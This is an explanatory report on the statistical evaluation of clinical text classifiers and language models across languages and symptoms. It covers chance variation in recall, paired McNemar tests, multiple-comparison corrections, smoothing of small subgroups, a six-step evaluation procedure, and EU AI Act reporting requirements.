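Suppose a system has a true recall of 80% in all twelve languages, and each language is tested on 24 different positive texts. The measured recalls will scatter around 80% with a standard deviation of 8.2 points. The highest and lowest of twelve draws from a normal distribution are 3.26 standard deviations apart on average, so the expected gap between the best and worst languages is about 27 points. The worst language would have a measured recall of about 67%, which a reader might mistake for a serious failure. A gap of more than about 38 points would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. With 246 positives per language, the expected gap shrinks to 8 points and the 5% limit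 to 12.

Parallel texts reduce this effect. If each language has its own sample, one may happen to get more of the difficult posts. Translations give every language the same posts, so a difficult sample lowers all the scores together and largely cancels out when the languages are compared. The table shows this in the results from Jannah and colleagues. It compares the actual spread of recall across the twelve languages with the spread that chance alone would produce if each language had its own posts and GPT-5 were equally good in all of them.

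| Symptom | Positive posts | Spread expected from separate samples (standard deviation) | Actual spread (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headache | 77 | 3.4 points | 1.9 points |
| Diarrhoea | 64 | 4.4 points | 2.3 points |
| Cough | 80 | 5.3 points | 2.3 points |
| Fever | 93 | 4.9 points | 5.2 points |
| Cold | 90 | 4.6 points | 5.4 points |
| Runny nose | 123 | 4.5 points | 5.9 points |
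| Influenza | 24 | 8.1 points | 12.9 points |
| Hay fever | 46 | 6.8 points | 20.9 points |

For headache, diarrhoea and cough, the languages differ less than would be expected by chance if each language were tested on different posts. If the results for the same post in two languages have a correlation of *ρ*, the spread expected by chance is multiplied by √(1 − *ρ*). The figures for these three symptoms suggest a correlation of at least 0.7 to 0.8. A correlation of 0.75 would halve the gap expected by chance in the influenza example, from 27 points to about 13.

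If GPT-5 were equally good in every language, a spread as large as the one for influenza would arise well under 1% of the time, even with separate samples. Its performance therefore probably does differ by language, although 24 posts are too few to rank the languages reliably.

Translating the same posts into every language makes estimates of the differences between languages more precise, but not estimates of overall recall. If the 24 posts are unusually easy, measured recall will be too high in every language.

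### Comparing answers patient by patient

With parallel texts, an evaluator can use the exact McNemar test, as for the dental antibiotic cases. The smallest possible p-value depends on the net loss of correct answers. If the system loses *k* correct answers and gains none, the p-value is 2 × (1/2)ᵏ. A net loss of three gives a p-value of at least 0.25, and a net loss of six gives at least 0.03. If the system also gains some correct answers, the same net loss gives a higher p-value because the changes are more evenly split between losses and gains.

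The 20 Nigerian cases that Gabriel and Yusuf wrote in three varieties of language show the difference this makes.

| Model and language | Correct diagnoses lost | Wrong diagnoses corrected | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Pidgin | 3 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Yoruba-inflected English | 4 | 0 | 0.13 |
| NatLAS, Pidgin | 7 or 8 | 1 or 2 | 0.07 or 0.11 |
| NatLAS, Yoruba-inflected English | 5 | 3 | 0.73 |

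In Pidgin, NatLAS's correct diagnoses fell from 17 to 11. The p-value for this loss is at least 0.07, because the model changed half its diagnoses and corrected at least one. The two totals alone would allow a p-value as low as 0.03. Gabriel and Yusuf describe the loss of accuracy in both models as significant, but none of the four results is significant at the usual 5% level.

The results also do not show that the models are stable. Llama lost three of 20 diagnoses in Pidgin, and the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of such losses runs from 3% to 38%. That range is too wide for a clinic to judge whether such losses are rare or common.

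Splitting the cases by diagnosis would leave very few to test in each class. Eleven of the patients have COVID-19, five have another pneumonia and four have no disease. Even if a model got all five cases of other pneumonia right in English and wrong in Pidgin, the p-value would be 0.06.

A paired test, which describes each patient in both languages, can need far fewer patients than an unpaired one. Suppose a change of language lowers accuracy from 80% to 65%, because the system's diagnosis goes from right to wrong for 20% of patients and from wrong to right for 5%. A paired test needs about 85 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. An unpaired test, with different patients in each language, would need about 135 per language, or 270 in all.

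The test should treat each patient, rather than each run, as one observation, because thirty runs of one description are still evidence about one patient. The evaluator can average each patient's runs, then compare the averages across languages.

### Ninety-six comparisons

If an evaluator tests all 96 combinations of language and symptom at the 5% level, about five will look significant even if the system is equally good everywhere. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false finding would be over 99%.

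The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which here lowers the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.0005. That prevents most false findings, but it also makes real failures hard to detect in small cells. Suppose a system normally finds 80% of influenza posts and is tested on 24 of them in one language. After the correction, the shortfall would be significant only if the system found 11 or fewer. If true recall in that language were 60%, the test would detect the drop about one time in nine.

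Testing only influenza, in twelve languages, barely helps. The system would now fail if it found 12 posts or fewer, and the evaluator would detect a true recall of 60% about one time in five. With 246 influenza posts per language, the same test would detect it almost every time. So the number of positives matters much more here than the choice of correction.

Barocas and colleagues distinguish between confirmatory and exploratory evaluations. In a confirmatory evaluation, researchers state their hypotheses in advance and account for the other factors that affect performance, so the results can be conclusive evidence of a gap. This is most feasible with a few important groups. In an exploratory evaluation, researchers can look for gaps anywhere, but they need a further test to confirm what they find. Barocas and colleagues write that most well-known disaggregated evaluations are best understood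 as exploratory.

A health agency could do both on the same data. It might name influenza recall in each of the twelve languages as its main question, test those cells with the Bonferroni correction, and explore the other 84. For the exploration, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict:

1. Sort the *m* p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Choose an acceptable share of false findings, *q*.
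3. Find the largest rank *i* at which the p-value is no more than *i* × *q* / *m*.
4. Treat that result and all those with smaller p-values as findings.

With 84 cells and a *q* of 10%, the threshold is 0.0012 for the smallest p-value and 0.012 for the tenth smallest. The agency should then collect new texts for the cells that stand out and retest those cells, because the most extreme results in a search are usually partly due to luck.

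### Borrowing information from other groups

Data from larger cells can also improve the performance estimates for small ones. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to do this for groups that combine several characteristics, such as race, age and sex. For a symptom classifier, the characteristics would be language and symptom.

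The method starts with the raw score in each cell, such as GPT-5's recall for coughs in Lao. It then estimates every cell's true score as an overall level plus adjustments for the language, the symptom and that particular combination. It can also include other features, such as the average length of the texts. The method chooses the overall level and the adjustments that minimise:

sum over cells of (estimate − raw score)² / variance of the raw score + *λ* × (sum of the sizes of all the adjustments)

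The first part keeps the estimates close to the raw scores, especially in large cells, where the raw scores are more reliable. The second part penalises adjustments, so the method makes only those that improve the fit enough to outweigh the penalty. The estimates equal the raw scores when *λ* is zero and are the same for every cell when it is very large. The evaluator chooses *λ* by repeatedly fitting the model to part of the data and checking it on the rest.

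Herlihy and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicts whether diabetes patients will return to hospital within 30 days. They drew samples of 5,000 admissions from a set of nearly 74,000, so they could compare the estimates with the scores on the full set. Even in samples this large, nearly half of the 32 groups had fewer than 25 patients, and only six patients were Hispanic women over 80. The method was much more accurate than the raw scores, particularly in groups of 25 or fewer. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true score about as often as they should. Two older, simpler ways of pulling scores towards an average did about as well.

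Herlihy and colleagues found no detectable difference between groups in the share of returning patients that the model missed, but the intervals were very wide. They conclude that the sample was too small to show whether the groups differed.

A second test, on speech recognition, shows how ignoring repeated data from the same person can mislead evaluators. The dataset has 4,282 recordings but only 105 speakers. When Herlihy and colleagues treated every recording as independent, race and gender seemed to interact, meaning that their combined effect differed from the sum of their separate effects. When they first averaged each speaker's recordings, the evidence for an interaction disappeared, though the separate effects remained. A hospital with several notes per patient could make the same mistake by treating each note as independent.

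The test for interactions would also be useful for languages. If recall for hay fever in Lao is low only because recall is lower for Lao and for hay fever in general, broader training in Lao and better instructions about hay fever might fix it. If recall is lower than expected from those two effects together, the developer should look for a problem specific to hay fever in Lao, such as an ambiguous word.

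### When smoothing hides a failure

The same borrowing can hide a real failure in a small cell. Empirical Bayes, one of the simpler methods that Herlihy and colleagues tested, makes the effect easy to calculate:

estimate = average + (raw score − average) × *T* / (*T* + *V*)

Here *T* is the variance of the true scores between groups, and *V* is the variance of the raw score due to chance. Suppose recall averages 80% across languages, the true scores typically vary by 5 points, and a system finds only 12 of 24 influenza posts in Filipino. The raw recall is 50%, but the smoothed estimate is 72%. If the system really misses half of such posts, perhaps because of one ambiguous word, smoothing has hidden most of the failure. With 246 posts and the same raw recall, the estimate would be 56%.

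Structured regression has the same weakness when a failure affects only one small cell. The system may do well on Filipino overall and on influenza overall, so only the adjustment for influenza in Filipino can reveal the failure, and the penalty may reduce that adjustment to zero. Smoothing is safer when similar cells have similar problems, as in the six languages with low scores for hay fever.

The evaluator should publish the raw counts next to the smoothed estimates. If the two differ greatly for a dangerous error, the evaluator should collect more examples in that cell. Herlihy and colleagues tested their method in only two domains, neither involving clinical text, so the method also needs to be checked on clinical notes or messages before a hospital relies on it.

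### The evaluation in order

An evaluation could follow these six steps. Each would have caught at least one failure or error in the studies described earlier.

1. Clinicians decide which errors would do the most harm and set a minimum recall for the most important classes, before anyone sees the results. For the Indian maternal health messages, this would have drawn attention to emergencies labelled "non-emergency", which were more common in native script. For the Hausa answers, it would have forced the raters to agree on what counts as harmful before they scored anything.
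2. The evaluator samples texts separately for each language, script and class, and records how common each combination is in real use. Splitting by script reveals the gap between native-script and romanised messages. Having enough spinal and hip notes in every language exposes a program that looks only at the script of an orthopaedic note. If the team also trains the classifier, all of a patient's notes must go either into training or into the test.
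3. Native speakers check translations of some of the texts, and the evaluator runs the system on each version several times. This reveals changed answers that totals hide, such as NatLAS's in Pidgin, and differences that a single run can miss, such as the lack of emergency advice in Japanese for the headache case.
4. The evaluator publishes a confusion matrix for each language and script, with counts and confidence intervals. This would have exposed the poor detection of hay fever in six languages and the inconsistent scores in the orthopaedic study.
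5. The evaluator counts blank replies, refusals, answers in the wrong language and answers in the wrong format, separately for each language. This would have distinguished MedGemma's blank replies in Hausa from other models' harmful ones, and shown how few Gemini answers remained after the researchers excluded failed requests.
6. For each language, the evaluator reports calibration error, the acceptance rate, the accuracy of accepted labels and how many dangerous errors remain after deferral. The evaluator also names the worst language and gives its confidence interval. This would have revealed the low coverage in Somali and GPT-6 Luna's low acceptance rate in Swahili.

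A language can have the worst results just by chance. One solution is to identify the worst language using half of the texts and measure the classifier's performance on it using the other half.

The following invented results for one language show what the fourth and fifth steps would produce.

| True class | Labelled emergency | Labelled routine | Labelled unclear | No usable answer | Total | Recall (95% interval) |
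|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 190 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 250 | 76% (70% to 81%) |
| Routine | 30 | 498 | 60 | 12 | 600 | 83% (80% to 86%) |
| Unclear | 6 | 27 | 111 | 6 | 150 | 74% (66% to 80%) |

The system labels 12% of emergencies "routine", with a confidence interval from 9% to 17%. If the clinicians had set a limit of 5%, the system would fail the test, whatever its overall accuracy. Leaving out the ten emergencies without a usable answer would raise recall from 76% to 79%, although those patients got no help from the system. Barocas and colleagues describe a similar problem with software that identifies faces, which first has to detect a face. A test that uses only successfully detected faces misses failures in detection.

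The evaluator deliberately included many emergencies, so precision on the test set may not match precision on real messages. Of the 226 texts the classifier labelled "emergency", 190 (84%) are emergencies. If only 5% of real messages were emergencies, 90% were routine and 5% were unclear, the same error rates would give a precision of about 45%.

### What guidance asks for

Barocas and colleagues advise evaluators to document their choices, including which groups they compare and why. Their main example is software that analyses faces, where groups are usually defined by race, gender, age and skin tone. They note that US regulators require clinical trial results to be reported by race, gender and age. An evaluator of a clinical text classifier would have to add language and script.

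They also found few well-known examples of developers evaluating their own systems in this way, perhaps because companies rarely publish the results. They suggest this could change if more developers adopt model cards, short documents describing a model's purpose, performance and limits. *Metrics Reloaded*, a widely used guide to choosing performance measures, is for image analysis, so a team working with text would have to adapt it.

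*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a study of language models in medicine should report. Its checklist has 19 main items and 50 subitems, and 14 of the main items and 32 of the subitems apply to every type of study.

A checklist doesn't ensure that researchers do the analysis. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology*, a review of 23 studies, used the TRIPOD-LLM checklist to assess their reporting. Few addressed fairness, bias or the setting where people would use the model. Many left out details of the prompts and data, which readers would need to check a gap between languages.

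### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems come close to requiring results by language, though they don't name language. The European Commission's text of *Article 13* requires the instructions for such a system to give its accuracy, the measures used and, "when appropriate", its performance for specific groups of people on whom it is meant to be used.

The European Commission's text of *Article 10* requires test sets to be sufficiently representative and to have suitable statistical properties, including, "where applicable", for the groups concerned. They must also reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting as far as the system's purpose requires. A service for Hindi speakers who mostly type in Latin letters could hardly meet that standard with a test in Devanagari alone.

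Article 10 also requires developers to look for biases that could harm people's health or fundamental rights, or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination based on language. A developer would therefore find it hard to justify ignoring language in a system for patients who speak different languages, though regulators and courts have yet to settle how much testing is enough.

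The technical documentation has to go further than the instructions. The European Commission's text of *Annex IV*, as originally adopted, requires developers to report accuracy for specific groups as well as overall, and to explain why the chosen measures are appropriate. A developer who reported only weighted F1 would have to justify that choice. But the documentation goes to regulators, so a hospital or a patient may never see it.

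As of December 2026, none of these rules for high-risk systems applies. The EU postponed them through a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include the triage of emergency patients, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. The rules may not apply at all to a classifier in neither group, such as one that only sorts old notes for research.

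Developers also have little official guidance on how to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an overview updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines for the technical standards on high-risk systems. By October they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. The law's articles set no minimum number of texts per group and no limit on the gap between groups, so for now a developer could test a system on 24 emergencies in a language and report the result as its performance for that group.
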